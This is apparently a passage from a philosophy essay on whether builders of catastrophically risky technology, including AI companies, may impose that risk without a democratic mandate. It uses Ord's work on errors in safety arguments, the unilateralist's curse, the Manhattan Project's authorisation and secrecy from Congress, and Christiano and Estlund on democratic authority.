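The error in the Castle Bravo calculation makes it harder to cite the ignition calculation as a success. Ord points out that the bomb's designers had spent longer on the Castle Bravo calculation and knew more about fusion by then. He thinks the chance of a major error in the ignition argument should have been below 1%, but he is not confident that it was. If, for illustration, that chance was 1%, and ignition had one chance in a thousand if the argument was flawed, the total risk was one in 100,000, over three times the larger of the limits attributed to Compton.

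Ord and colleagues argue that this way of thinking does not bring back the problem of paralysis, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. They see no plausible mechanism by which a dropped pencil destroys the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel. A builder who estimates the risk at one in a billion cannot say that unknown errors might equally well make the project safer, because that estimate, unlike a middling one, has almost no room to fall. A second, independent argument for the project's safety helps, because both arguments would have to fail together.

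The formula has much less effect on the figures AI leaders give. As Ord and colleagues say, allowing for a small chance of error might turn 10% into 10.001%, which nobody would notice. If Musk or Amodei is mistaken, the true risk could as easily be 2% as 40%. The formula would matter if a company claimed, before releasing a powerful system, that it had reduced the risk of disaster to one in a billion. The companies' leaders don't currently claim this, so their case has to rest on the second premise.

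### Particle colliders

More recently, physicists have had to argue that the risk of catastrophe from their own work is close to zero. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory and the Large Hadron Collider at CERN smash particles together at very high energies. Critics feared that a collision might produce a black hole or a "strangelet", a clump of unusual matter that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Governments paid for both machines, but physicists made the case that they were safe, and some of those physicists were closely involved with the experiments.

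The main defence of the collider experiments was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon. One influential paper used this evidence to put an upper limit of two in a billion per year on the strangelet risk at Brookhaven. Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in its argument. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is far higher than the risk it was meant to rule out.

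The argument for the collider's safety did have a gap, and the collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom closed it. They noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because even in a universe where planets often blew up, every observer would be living on one that hadn't. After correcting for this, they estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original paper had claimed. But until then, the collider's operators had unknowingly relied on a flawed report.

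Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, criticised the standard of safety as well as the reasoning. With six billion people alive at the time, an annual risk of two in a billion allows for 12 expected deaths a year. Kent compared this with the rules on radiation hazards and concluded that consistency would require a bound of about one in a million billion per year, which is two million times stricter. Kent set that bound without placing any value on future generations, and thought that including them could justify a far lower one. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* similarly argues that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is "alarmingly high" when the whole world could be lost.

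Safety arguments can quickly become outdated. The physicist Frank Wilczek had argued that accelerators of the day could not produce black holes, but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) records that advances in string theory later undermined his assumptions. Michelangelo Mangano of CERN afterwards spoke of a probability of disaster below 10^-40. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) grants that a risk that small would be safe to ignore, but objects that the probability of an error in the estimate is much larger than 10^-40.

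Mangano's published work with Steven Giddings is stronger than that remark. They first argue that any black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would be electrically charged, and cosmic rays would have left similar ones trapped inside the Earth long ago. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would already have destroyed old, dense stars or they would grow too slowly to threaten the planet. Ord and colleagues praise this layered structure, but they did not think the safety report should settle the question.

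### If someone else would build it anyway

Builders of a dangerous technology usually defend it by saying that it is coming regardless and that it had better come from them. Few compare a world that has the technology with one that doesn't. This defense usually supplies the second premise, and it can be a good argument. If a company is certain that its rivals will create a 15% risk of catastrophe if it stays out, and that it can lower the total to 10% by taking part, then staying out makes everyone less safe.

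The conclusion depends on how sure the company is that its rivals will go ahead without it. If there is only an even chance that they will, staying out carries a risk of 7.5%, and building raises it to 10%. On these numbers, the company should build only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rivals will go ahead. The 10% must cover the rivals' systems as well as the company's own, because a new entrant doesn't remove the others from the field. It must also include the risk from any hurry that the extra competition causes.

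The Manhattan Project relied on this argument, and for most of the war the argument was wrong. Ellsberg says that the project's founders never had direct intelligence of a German crash programme but assumed, plausibly, that there was one because German scientists had discovered fission. Germany had given up any serious attempt in 1942. By late 1944 the British had concluded as much, and the head of their mission told Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, who then left the project. By Ellsberg's account, officials threatened to deport Rotblat if he told his colleagues why he was leaving, and the others kept working. Fear of a German bomb may have justified the ignition risk in 1942, but it could not justify that risk at the test in July 1945, when Germany had already surrendered.

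Compton at first rejected the argument even on its own terms. If the danger of igniting the atmosphere was real, he would rather let the Nazis win. That position was also flawed, because a German bomb would have carried the same danger. Giving up the American project would have protected the world only if the Germans also failed or held back.

When several builders each go ahead because they expect the others to, they make one another's forecasts come true, even if all of them are honest. A single company can't prevent this by staying out, but a government could prevent it among the companies in its territory by stopping them all at once. The company therefore has to choose between building the technology and leaving it to rivals, while the public sometimes has the option of nobody building it. Rivals abroad would remain, and against them a national government has the same problem as the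 company.

### Several builders judging alone

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who care only about the common good and can each take an action that affects all the others. The paper shows that if each person acts on their own judgment, the group will take the action more often than it should.

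A dangerous project can go ahead if just one builder wrongly judges it safe. Suppose five builders are considering a project that is in fact too dangerous, and each has a 20% chance of making that mistake. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so there is a 67% chance that at least one goes ahead. If the five agreed instead to follow the majority, the project would go ahead only if at least three made the same mistake, and the chance of that is only about 6%.

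This is a problem for the third premise in particular. Each of the five builders may have been careful, and someone who is right four times out of five can fairly be called reasonable. But if every reasonable builder may go ahead, the most optimistic one decides for all of them. Giving each builder a veto would create the opposite problem. If the project were actually safe and each builder had a 20% chance of wrongly judging it unsafe, at least one would block it 67% of the time.

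Ord describes physicists who briefly avoided the curse. In March 1939 Szilard, Teller and Fermi met in New York to decide whether to publish evidence that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. Fermi wanted to publish, the other two did not, and Fermi gave way to the majority. Szilard also asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris to keep quiet, but the New York vote did not bind them. They published papers in *Nature* in March and April that made the possibility plain to physicists everywhere. On 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a secret project at the war office followed.

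Not everyone accepts that the curse is a serious problem. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* quotes Bostrom and colleagues' own concession that history does not clearly favour their advice to conform. That seems right, since much of science also came from people who ignored the consensus of their day. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* argues that a rational agent can allow for the effect. A builder who notices that four well-informed rivals have all declined to proceed should take this as evidence for more caution. In frontier AI, however, each company sees its rivals building and may take that as reassurance, even though they are building partly because of the same pressure to keep up.

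The 67% also assumes that the five make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful for the AI companies. Their researchers read the same papers and often move between firms. In the extreme case, where all five always made the same mistake, the chance that somebody proceeds would fall to 20%. A vote among them would then be no help, and only someone outside the group could catch the error.

### What builders know, and what they stand to gain

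The best argument for the estimate thesis is that builders usually understand the danger better than anyone else. Teller found the ignition problem while working on the project, and a congressional committee probably wouldn't have thought of it. Outsiders can also be badly wrong. In 1975 the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley revived the claim that ignition was a real danger in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and Bethe had to explain again why it was nonsense. Voters know even less about such matters.

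A public body would also need an estimate, and would have to get much of it from the builders and work with whatever data exist. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on when they warned against the launch. Decisions about risk often rest on rough, disputed probabilities drawn from expert opinion, and these are unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options. It would be unfair to reject Amodei's 25% because it is a guess but accept a regulator's guess because it is official.

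This reply is correct, but it supports the first premise and does not affect the third. The surgeon also knew more than the patient. Whoever makes the decision has reason to listen to the builders because of their expertise, but a regulator who simply copied their estimate would repeat all its errors.

Builders also have an interest in what their risk estimate concludes. Anthropic's investors put in their money hoping that the company would keep building. Ord and colleagues list the desire for a particular result as a likely source of bias in risk models, one that affects protesters as well as advocates. A founder who publicly admits to a 25% chance of disaster is evidently not hiding the danger. The temptation is stronger when the founder judges whether going ahead is still better than stopping, because that depends on how reckless the rivals are and how much good the company can do by staying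 in front. No physics experiment can measure either of those, and the founder's fortune depends on the answer.

Expertise also doesn't determine what level of risk is acceptable. Compton supposedly settled on three in a million, Aaronson would tolerate up to 2% for AI, and Kent's bound for a collider was one in a million billion per year. Part of this spread is sensible, because AI might save lives on a scale that a physics experiment won't. The rest reflects how much weight each person gives to other people's deaths and to future generations, which physicists and founders have no special knowledge about. Kent wanted society to agree on the limit before anyone had an experiment to defend, and wanted people with no stake in the result to take part in the debate.

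## How the Manhattan Project was authorised, and whether that was a democratic mandate

If society is to agree on an acceptable level of risk, as Kent wanted, an elected government is the obvious way to decide. The Manhattan Project is the usual example. Roosevelt ordered it and Congress voted the money, but very few members of Congress knew about the bomb, which weakens the claim that the American people authorised it through their representatives.

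### From a letter to an industrial programme

In the letter he signed on 2 August 1939, Einstein suggested that Roosevelt choose someone to keep in touch with the physicists, who might also find private donors to speed up the research. This was much less than a government bomb project. Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the president, delivered the letter on 11 October. Sachs recalled Roosevelt concluding that the aim was to stop the Nazis from blowing America up. Roosevelt then set up a committee on uranium, which met on 21 October with Szilard, Wigner and Teller attending. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the history that the government published days after Hiroshima, the committee mentioned a bomb as one possibility and recommended buying 50 tons of uranium oxide. The first funding was $6,000. So far the scientists had taken the initiative, and nobody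 had commissioned a bomb.

Hewlett and Anderson, the official historians of the Atomic Energy Commission, place the fundamental decision two years later. On 9 October 1941 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime science office, told Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace that a British committee thought a bomb was feasible. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* describes a more limited decision, in which Roosevelt told Bush to move as quickly as possible but to come back for permission before going beyond research and development. Roosevelt also said he could find a way to pay for the work.

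Roosevelt restricted discussion of policy to six people, later known as the Top Policy Group. Reed, a physicist who has worked through the project's files, lists them as Roosevelt, Wallace, Bush, Bush's deputy James Conant, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army's chief of staff, General George Marshall. Voters had elected only Roosevelt and Wallace. Wallace, Stimson and Bush met on 16 December 1941, nine days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and Smyth notes that Marshall and Conant also belonged to the group. In March 1942, Bush confirmed in *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* that general policy was still confined to Wallace, Stimson, Marshall, Conant and himself, though Wallace had invited the budget director to one meeting to discuss money.

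Roosevelt's best-known approval is a handwritten note to Bush in which he wrote "OK" and advised Bush to keep the enclosed report in his own safe. The Department of Energy, following Hewlett and Anderson, dates the note to 19 January 1942. Reed points out that the month could also be read as "Jun", which would connect the note to a much larger plan. On 17 June Bush had sent Roosevelt a proposal for $85 million of construction, including a reactor and plants to separate uranium isotopes. Whichever month is correct, the covering letter to that plan is marked "V.B. OK FDR", so Roosevelt did approve it. If any single act commissioned the bomb, as opposed to research on it, it was probably this approval. The plan described the factories in detail and predicted a bomb by early 1944, but it left open whether the weapon was meant to deter Germany or to destroy a city.

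Roosevelt had already agreed in October 1941 that the Army could take part. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives the need for security and the Army engineers' experience in building large plants as the reasons for bringing the project under the Army in 1942. In September a conference that included Stimson and Marshall put a Military Policy Committee in charge of developing and manufacturing the bomb and planning its use. Bush, the chairman, named an admiral and two generals, including Groves, as the other members, and none of the four held elected office.

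By December the plan had outgrown its budget. In *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, Bush (1942) told Wallace, Stimson and Marshall that the whole programme would cost about $400 million and that production might begin around the end of 1944. He thought Germany might be as much as a year ahead, but admitted that he had almost no real information. Roosevelt approved the programme on 28 December. According to Atomic Archive, it eventually cost more than $2 billion, so Roosevelt had approved about a fifth of what the government spent.

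Bush's report also shows that senior officials knowingly accepted a danger on behalf of people who had not heard of it. He wrote that making plutonium in reactors carried unusual hazards, including a very unlikely one, the "complete destruction of life within a large area". He recommended that the government indemnify its contractors against every claim for death or damage, and suggested that the reactors might have to go somewhere isolated, where only the workers would be in danger. But secrecy meant that most of the workers, and any neighbours who remained, could not weigh the danger and decide to leave.

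### Paying for the bomb without telling Congress

Groves's rule was that people should know only what they needed for their own jobs, and he applied it to members of Congress. At first this caused little trouble because the Army could draw on money that Congress had already voted for its engineers, as the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* explains. By early 1944 that money was no longer enough. The project needed at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, so Roosevelt told Stimson, Bush and Marshall to brief the leaders of both parties.

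On 18 February 1944 the three men met Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, and the majority and minority leaders. Stimson went through the costs, Bush described the science and the weapon's likely destructive power, and Marshall explained how it might help to win the war. The congressmen promised their full support. In June Stimson and Bush repeated the briefing for four senators. The two meetings briefed seven of the 531 members of Congress.

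Pry (2010), in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*, thinks historians have underrated these seven. He quotes Groves's later account, in which the War Department told Rayburn in advance where it had hidden its requests in the appropriations bill. Rayburn told the other two House leaders, and the three asked a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question those items. Senator Millard Tydings recalled in 1947 that Marshall had once asked his committee for a billion dollars without saying what it was for, and that the members asked whether a billion would be enough. The story may be exaggerated, but the project had spent $2.19 billion by the end of 1946.

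Pry is right that the project would have struggled without the congressional leaders, but they helped it mainly by keeping their colleagues from asking about it.

A few members of Congress asked questions anyway. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman's committee on waste in war production came across a huge plant at Pasco, Washington, where the Army was going to make plutonium. Stimson telephoned Truman on 17 June and persuaded him to drop the inquiry. The War Department also refused to let the committee visit the site.

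Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman on the Appropriations Committee, was harder to put off. Patterson (1945), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, describes a meeting with him on 24 February 1945. Patterson, the under secretary of war, supervised a fund that supplied part of the project's money. He had already told a closed subcommittee that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far, and had declined to answer several other questions. Engel said he had a duty to find out what the department was spending public money on, and threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson replied that the project was the War Department's most secret and most important, that leading scientists and companies supported it, and that he himself did not know what it was.

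Patterson recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel for the time being. Stimson and another congressman persuaded Engel not to object on the floor of the House, in return for a promised visit to some of the sites. In May 1945 Engel and four colleagues went to the Tennessee plant to check for waste. Groves guided them for two days, and they came back convinced that the money had been well spent. Nobody had invited them to consider whether the country should be building the bomb.

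### An election, an ally and a new president

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Winston Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York, and rejected a proposal to tell the world about the bomb. The physicist Niels Bohr had urged both of them to do so, hoping for an agreement on international control. In a secret memorandum, they wrote that the bomb might perhaps, "after mature consideration", be used against Japan. Less than two months later, Americans voted in a presidential election without knowing about the memorandum or the project. Truman, whom they elected vice president, did not know about the plan to use the bomb either.

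Briefing both parties' leaders had also made the bomb less likely to become an election issue, because a Republican leader who had promised silence could hardly attack Roosevelt for spending $2 billion on an untested weapon. Bipartisan briefings are usually defended as giving the opposition a chance to object, but these also bound to silence the only members of the opposition who knew enough to do so.

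In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill promised that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. This gave the British government a formal veto over an American attack on Hiroshima. Congress had no such right, and most of its members did not know that such an attack was possible. Britain gave its consent on 4 July 1945, the day before its general election.

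Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945. Truman received his first full briefing on 25 April, from Stimson and Groves. Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, notes that the meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes and doubts that anyone could have taken in so much unfamiliar material in that time. Truman had sought this information as a senator two years earlier, but Stimson had turned him away.

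### Five meanings of "authorised"

To say that the government authorised the bomb can mean several things, and some of them were much more fully present than others.

| Part of authorisation | What it requires | In the Manhattan Project |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Someone entitled to decide tells the builders to go ahead | Present: Roosevelt approved construction in June and December 1942 |
| Funding | The public pays, through money its legislature has voted | Present in form: Congress voted the money, mostly without knowing its purpose |
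| Direction | Public officials decide what the builders do | Present: the Military Policy Committee and Groves |
| Ownership | The public owns the plants and what they make | Present: companies ran many of the plants for the government |
| Accountability | The builders must answer to people outside the project who can stop it | Strong towards the president, slight towards Congress, absent towards voters |

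The first four make a project a state commission, and a dictatorship can supply all of them. Stalin ordered the Soviet bomb, and his government financed it, directed the work and owned the result. Only accountability distinguishes a democratic commission from the Soviet kind, and it was the weakest part of the American project.

### Five conditions for a democratic mandate

Five conditions make the idea of a democratic mandate concrete enough to test:

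1. Elected people gave the authority.
2. They knew what they were approving.
3. Their approval covered building the technology as well as using it.
4. Other people could challenge the decision.
5. Voters or their representatives could reverse it.

The third condition matters because constitutions regulate who may start a war in much more detail than who may invent a weapon. A catastrophic technology can endanger the public while its builders are still testing it.

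The project clearly met the first condition. Americans had re-elected Roosevelt in 1940, and he personally approved each large expansion. When he died, authority passed to his elected vice president.

How far it met the second condition depends on whose knowledge counts. Roosevelt knew a good deal, since Bush sent him costs, timetables and estimates of explosive power, and by 1943 the two were discussing how using the bomb against Japan might differ from using it against Germany. Yet Groves recalled that Roosevelt asked in December 1944 about using the bomb on Germany, although by then the project's planners no longer expected to have one before the following summer. Most likely nobody had told Roosevelt about the calculations of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

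Truman knew less. In an interview with Thomas for the American Institute of Physics, Wellerstein explains why he came to doubt that anyone had briefed Truman in detail on how the military would use the bomb. In July 1945 Truman wrote in his journal that he and Stimson had agreed on a military target, and that the victims would be soldiers and sailors, not women and children. The target was Hiroshima, a city of several hundred thousand people. If Truman believed what he wrote, the only elected official with the power to stop the attack had misunderstood what it would do. Seven members of Congress knew what the weapon was, and the great majority voted for it without knowing it existed.

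Under the third condition, approval was clearer for building the bomb than for using it. Roosevelt initialled the construction plan. No comparable document records a decision by Truman to bomb Hiroshima, though he certainly knew the bombing was planned and could have stopped it. A committee that Stimson appointed in May 1945, none of whose members then held elected office, recommended using the bomb without warning. Groves later described Truman's part as a decision not to interfere. It is also unclear whether any president formally approved the test in July, the first explosion that could have ignited the atmosphere. Anders (1988), in *Who Approved the Trinity Test*, began by assuming that Roosevelt or Truman had done so, but found nothing about it in the histories and memoirs. Truman knew that the test was coming, so he may have approved it by letting it happen.

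The project failed the fourth condition almost completely. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked every editor and broadcaster in the country not to mention atomic energy, uranium or a list of related subjects. Compliance was voluntary, but Army staff monitored about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines. When a *Washington Post* columnist reported late that year that Truman's committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar project, the Office of Censorship had the story withdrawn before it spread far. Bohr put his case to Roosevelt and Churchill in person, and the scientists who objected in 1945 had to send their objections up through the government. A farmer in Tennessee could complain about the price the Army paid for the land, but not about its intended use, which was secret. Pry puts the price at $34 an acre and the notice to leave at three weeks.

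The project was legally reversible, since Roosevelt could have cancelled it at any time and Congress could have refused to fund it. In practice, Congress couldn't reverse the decision because it didn't know about it, and those who did know had reasons to continue that did not depend on the war. Bush had argued in December 1942 that the work should perhaps go on even if the war was likely to end first, because other nations would build reactors and the United States had to be among them. The invention also couldn't be fully reversed, because even if a later Congress had ordered every bomb dismantled, other governments would still have known that one could be made.

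The project therefore had the approval of an elected president and the informed help of seven legislators, which is more than a private company normally has, but it did not have a full democratic mandate. This is a problem for people who use the mandate thesis against AI companies, because by the same standard Roosevelt had no right to impose a catastrophic risk either. They can accept that conclusion or relax the thesis's conditions in wartime. If they relax them, they have to explain why an emergency that a president declares is a stronger justification than one that a founder sincerely believes in.

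### A declared war and the need for secrecy

One argument that the Manhattan Project had a democratic mandate is that the public had already chosen the goal of winning the war and left the means to the president. Congress declared war on Japan on 8 December 1941, with a single vote against, and on Germany three days later. That same month it passed the First War Powers Act, which let the president reorganise government agencies and allow contracts outside the usual rules. Few people think that Congress should have debated radar in public, or that Roosevelt needed a separate vote before ordering a new kind of bomber. When a private founder cites an emergency to justify building dangerous technology, no comparable vote has established that emergency.

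This defence is convincing for ordinary weapons, but weaker for a weapon whose test might, as far as its builders knew at first, kill everyone. A vote for war accepts danger to soldiers, the enemy and, to some extent, civilians at home. It is hard to read it as permission to endanger all of humanity, including neutral countries. The defence also covers only work done to defeat Germany and Japan, so it does not support Bush's argument for continuing whether or not the bomb could affect the war.

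The second part of the defence is that the project had to be secret. If Congress had debated the bomb, Germany would have learned that America was building one and might have tried harder to build its own. Bush later argued that legislators could do their job without the details, because successful politicians are good at judging whom to trust. He said Congress put billions into the bomb because members trusted their leaders, and the leaders trusted Stimson.

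This argument has some merit, since voters rely on representatives, and representatives rely on committees, for nearly everything a government does. But such trust needs occasional checking, and Patterson's memorandum shows the War Department trying to prevent even a limited check. Secrecy also kept the Senate from learning things about the bomb that Stalin's government knew. The National Counterintelligence Center reports that by February 1943 American agents knew that information from the project's laboratory at Berkeley was reaching the Soviet Union. Four months later Stimson turned Truman away. Project investigators found no German espionage during the war, so secrecy may have worked against the enemy it was meant for.

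Keeping the project secret from Germany did not require keeping it from nearly all of Congress. Secrecy may justify closed meetings, but a committee of perhaps a dozen members, sworn to silence and entitled to see everything, could still have questioned the scientists, raised objections and threatened to cut off the money. It would have added very few people to such a large project. Patterson himself suggested that two senators and two congressmen visit the main sites, though he had only a general tour in mind and wanted the leaders to choose people of "outstanding discretion".

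Under Simmons's distinction between approval and authority, the public's later support for the bomb did not authorise the project. Defenders sometimes cite a Gallup poll from August 1945, in which 85% of Americans supported the bomb's use. The respondents were judging a weapon that had worked and had apparently ended the war. They could give their approval only because the test had not caused the catastrophe Teller first feared, which would have killed everyone.

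### Dahl on guardians and Scarry on consent

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) that Americans had handed decisions about these weapons to a small group and had never really controlled them. He called the alternative to democracy guardianship, the idea, dating back to Plato, that people with superior knowledge and virtue should rule. Nuclear weapons are the best case for guardianship because the subject is technical and mistakes could be fatal. Dahl took this case seriously and acknowledged that ordinary voters did not understand nuclear strategy.

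He replied that such a decision requires more than technical knowledge. Someone also has to judge which dangers are worth accepting and how much weight to give the deaths of foreigners, and physicists and generals have no special competence in those questions. Even their technical knowledge is limited, because there has never been a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed sides to learn from.

Dahl accepted that a people can delegate decisions to experts and still govern itself, provided that it keeps final control and can take the power back. If it gives up that control permanently, it has alienated its authority. The Manhattan Project doesn't fit either description neatly. Roosevelt was not a guardian, because voters had elected him and could remove him. But they could not take back a power they did not know he was using, and he left most of the decisions to Bush, Stimson and Groves, so for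 the public the arrangement worked much like guardianship.

The literary scholar Elaine Scarry makes a more radical criticism in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). She argues that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy because they remove two checks on war. The American constitution requires Congress to declare war, but a president can launch missiles in minutes without its approval. The second check is the population, because a government that wants to fight with rifles needs many people to carry them, and those people can refuse. Scarry reads the constitutional right to bear arms partly as a way of spreading this power across the population. With nuclear weapons, a handful of people can kill millions without anyone else's cooperation.

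Scarry's first brake, a declaration of war by Congress, had operated in 1945, because Congress had declared war on Japan years before Hiroshima. Her argument about missiles describes the standing arrangement that came later. Her second brake, the power of the people involved to refuse, is more relevant. Building the bomb took a workforce the size of a city, and a mass refusal would have stopped it, as a mutiny stops an army. But most of the workers did not know what they were making, and at one plant the managers gave them a false explanation of the process. The project therefore needed wide cooperation but not informed consent, a possibility that Scarry's contrast between rifles and missiles leaves out.

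One objection to Scarry is that the second brake was never very strong. The United States drafted about ten million men in the Second World War, and a conscript who refuses to fight may go to prison. Before there was a nuclear weapon, bombers let a few thousand airmen burn much of a city in one night, as they did in Tokyo in March 1945. Scarry could answer that the bomb pushed this tendency to its limit. That seems right, though it suggests that the loss of consent was gradual and began before the bomb.

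### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Once the bomb was public, Congress could debate it, and did so almost at once. On 3 October 1945 Truman asked Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill quickly, which would have given a new commission sweeping powers over atomic energy. Groves, Bush and Conant testified in favour. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence thought the bill acceptable, but Atomic Archive records that many of the scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge complained about it. Pry lists Szilard among the administration's witnesses for the bill, although he testified against it.

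Several congressmen also objected that the commission would have too much power over property and private citizens. Charles Clason, a Massachusetts Republican, asked Groves whether the bill would put Congress "out of the picture except as regards appropriations", and Groves answered yes. The wartime project had worked in much the same way, and many members did not want to continue that arrangement.

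The Senate set up its own committee under Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat. The Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) began hearings on 27 November and published the testimony. McMahon introduced a rival bill in December, both houses passed a version of it the following summer, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. The act moved control of the bomb from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a Joint Committee of nine senators and nine representatives to oversee the commission. The commission could make bombs only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year.

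The Act came much closer to a mandate under the five conditions than anything before it. Elected representatives passed it after months of public argument, and organised opposition had already defeated one version. It explicitly covered the production of bombs, which required the president's consent every year. Congress could also amend the Act, as it did in 1954. However, members of Congress did not agree that the country might want to give up the weapon. Pry reports that the Senate rejected Groves's suggestion to put that possibility into the text.

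Congress was only partly informed when it passed the Act. Everyone who voted knew what an atomic bomb was and what it had done to two cities. But Congress did not know about the Quebec Agreement, and the Act's strict limits on sharing information cut Britain off from work it had helped to start. Leading members of the Joint Committee were furious when they learned in 1947 that Britain still held a veto over American use of the bomb. The Act also extended wartime secrecy into peacetime by restricting all information about the design and manufacture of atomic weapons unless the commission released it. The public had openly approved this system, but most later decisions under it would be kept secret from them.

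### The hydrogen bomb

The system's first major decision concerned the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion and can be made almost as powerful as its designers like. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers held their crucial meeting from 28 to 30 October, according to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*. Congress had created this General Advisory Committee in the 1946 Act, and Oppenheimer chaired it.

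All eight members who attended advised against an all-out effort to build the new bomb. Six of them wanted the United States never to build it, and warned that it could become a weapon of genocide. The other two, Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other nations to join it in promising not to develop the bomb. Three of the Atomic Energy Commission's five members also opposed going ahead. Military leaders wanted the bomb, and so did McMahon, who by then chaired the Joint Committee and wrote to urge Truman to build it. On 31 January 1950, after a final meeting that is said to have lasted seven minutes, Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue.

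The scientists' opposition does not undermine Truman's democratic mandate for the decision, although they may have been right on the merits. People often cite the decision as a case of a politician ignoring the experts, but if the committee's advice had bound him, eight unelected scientists would have decided the matter, which is the guardianship that Dahl rejected. The mandate thesis requires an elected president to hear the advice and make the decision himself, as Truman did. He had also won an election in his own right in 1948, and this time he had been told what the weapon would do before he decided. This was a rare case of a government considering whether to build a weapon as a separate question, years before anyone could use it.

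The decision does worse when judged by whether people could challenge it. The scientists' report stayed secret until the 1970s. The public learned about the argument largely by accident, when Senator Edwin Johnson mentioned the superbomb on television in November 1949. Twelve physicists, including Bethe, publicly asked the government to promise never to use the weapon first, but not until four days after Truman's announcement. Congress held no separate vote on whether to build it, though the Joint Committee followed the question closely and voters could at least respond to the announcement in the November 1950 congressional elections.

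The government could still have abandoned the hydrogen bomb before a test showed that it worked. In 1952 Bush, who had brought the first proposals to Roosevelt eleven years earlier, asked the government to postpone the first full-scale test until after the presidential election. He thought it wrong to make a new president responsible for something already done. The government carried out the test on 1 November, three days before the vote.

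## What a democratic mandate can and cannot permit

The hydrogen bomb test that Bush wanted to postpone took place on Enewetak, an atoll in the Marshall Islands, and destroyed one of its islands. Waiting for the presidential election would have made no difference to the people of Enewetak, who had no vote in it and whom the Navy had moved to another atoll in 1947.

According to the strong mandate thesis, a democratic mandate is enough to make a catastrophic risk permissible. A fair test of this claim assumes a perfect mandate, in which an elected government tells voters everything it knows and asks them about building the technology as well as using it. Opponents can campaign freely, and the government will stop if a later vote goes against it. This mandate meets all five conditions, which the Manhattan Project met only in part.

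### Why a vote can bind the people who lose it

People who vote against a tax still have to pay it. If they are sure the majority is wrong, it is not obvious why they should.

Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, bases the duty to obey democratic decisions on equality. People who share a society disagree about what is just, and each has a strong interest in having their own judgment respected. When everyone has an equal say in settling the question, they can all see that they are being treated as equals. Someone who ignores the result because they know better is claiming a larger say than everyone else.

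On this view, a majority loses its authority when it clearly violates the equality that its authority rests on. Even a small violation can be enough. Christiano thinks that if a legislature barred one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two, that would justify overturning the decision.

Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, doubts that fairness alone can explain why democratic decisions bind people. Tossing a coin is also fair, since it treats citizens equally by giving none of them any influence, and it saves the cost of a campaign. Yet hardly anyone would accept laws made this way. Estlund concludes that democratic decisions are binding partly because discussion and voting tend to produce better decisions than chance would.

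Estlund's model for democratic authority is the jury. After a proper trial, a jailer should not release a prisoner he privately believes is innocent. The verdict binds him even if it is mistaken, but it would not if trials were no better than lotteries at finding the guilty. Similarly, an unjust law can bind people, within limits that Estlund does not specify here. Experts might make better laws, but that does not give them the right to rule, because other people can reasonably doubt that these experts know best. The same objection applies to a builder who relies on the estimate thesis.

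The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that a majority can be much more accurate than its individual voters. If each voter has a 51% chance of picking the better of two options, and voters make their mistakes independently, a majority of 1,000 voters will be right about 73% of the time and a majority of 10,000 about 98% of the time. But if each voter has only a 49% chance, a large electorate is almost certain to be wrong. Estlund thinks that people with a shared prejudice can easily do worse than a coin toss, so he relies on the benefits of discussion instead, and does not claim that voters are very accurate.

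Most citizens have never agreed to be governed. Estlund argues that if they would have been wrong to refuse consent, they are bound as though they had given it. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* objects that consent people merely ought to have given cannot create authority. It adds that if such consent could create authority, it would bind people to whichever procedure best solved their moral problems, which might not be democratic.

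### A referendum on a 10% risk

A country of 300 million people is considering a project that would probably cure most diseases but has a 10% chance of killing everyone on Earth. After a year of debate, 102 million people vote in favour and 98 million vote against.

The strong mandate thesis implies that the government may go ahead. Christiano's and Estlund's theories might support this, because everybody in the country had an equal say, the risk falls on them all equally, and a long public debate probably leads to better decisions than a coin toss.

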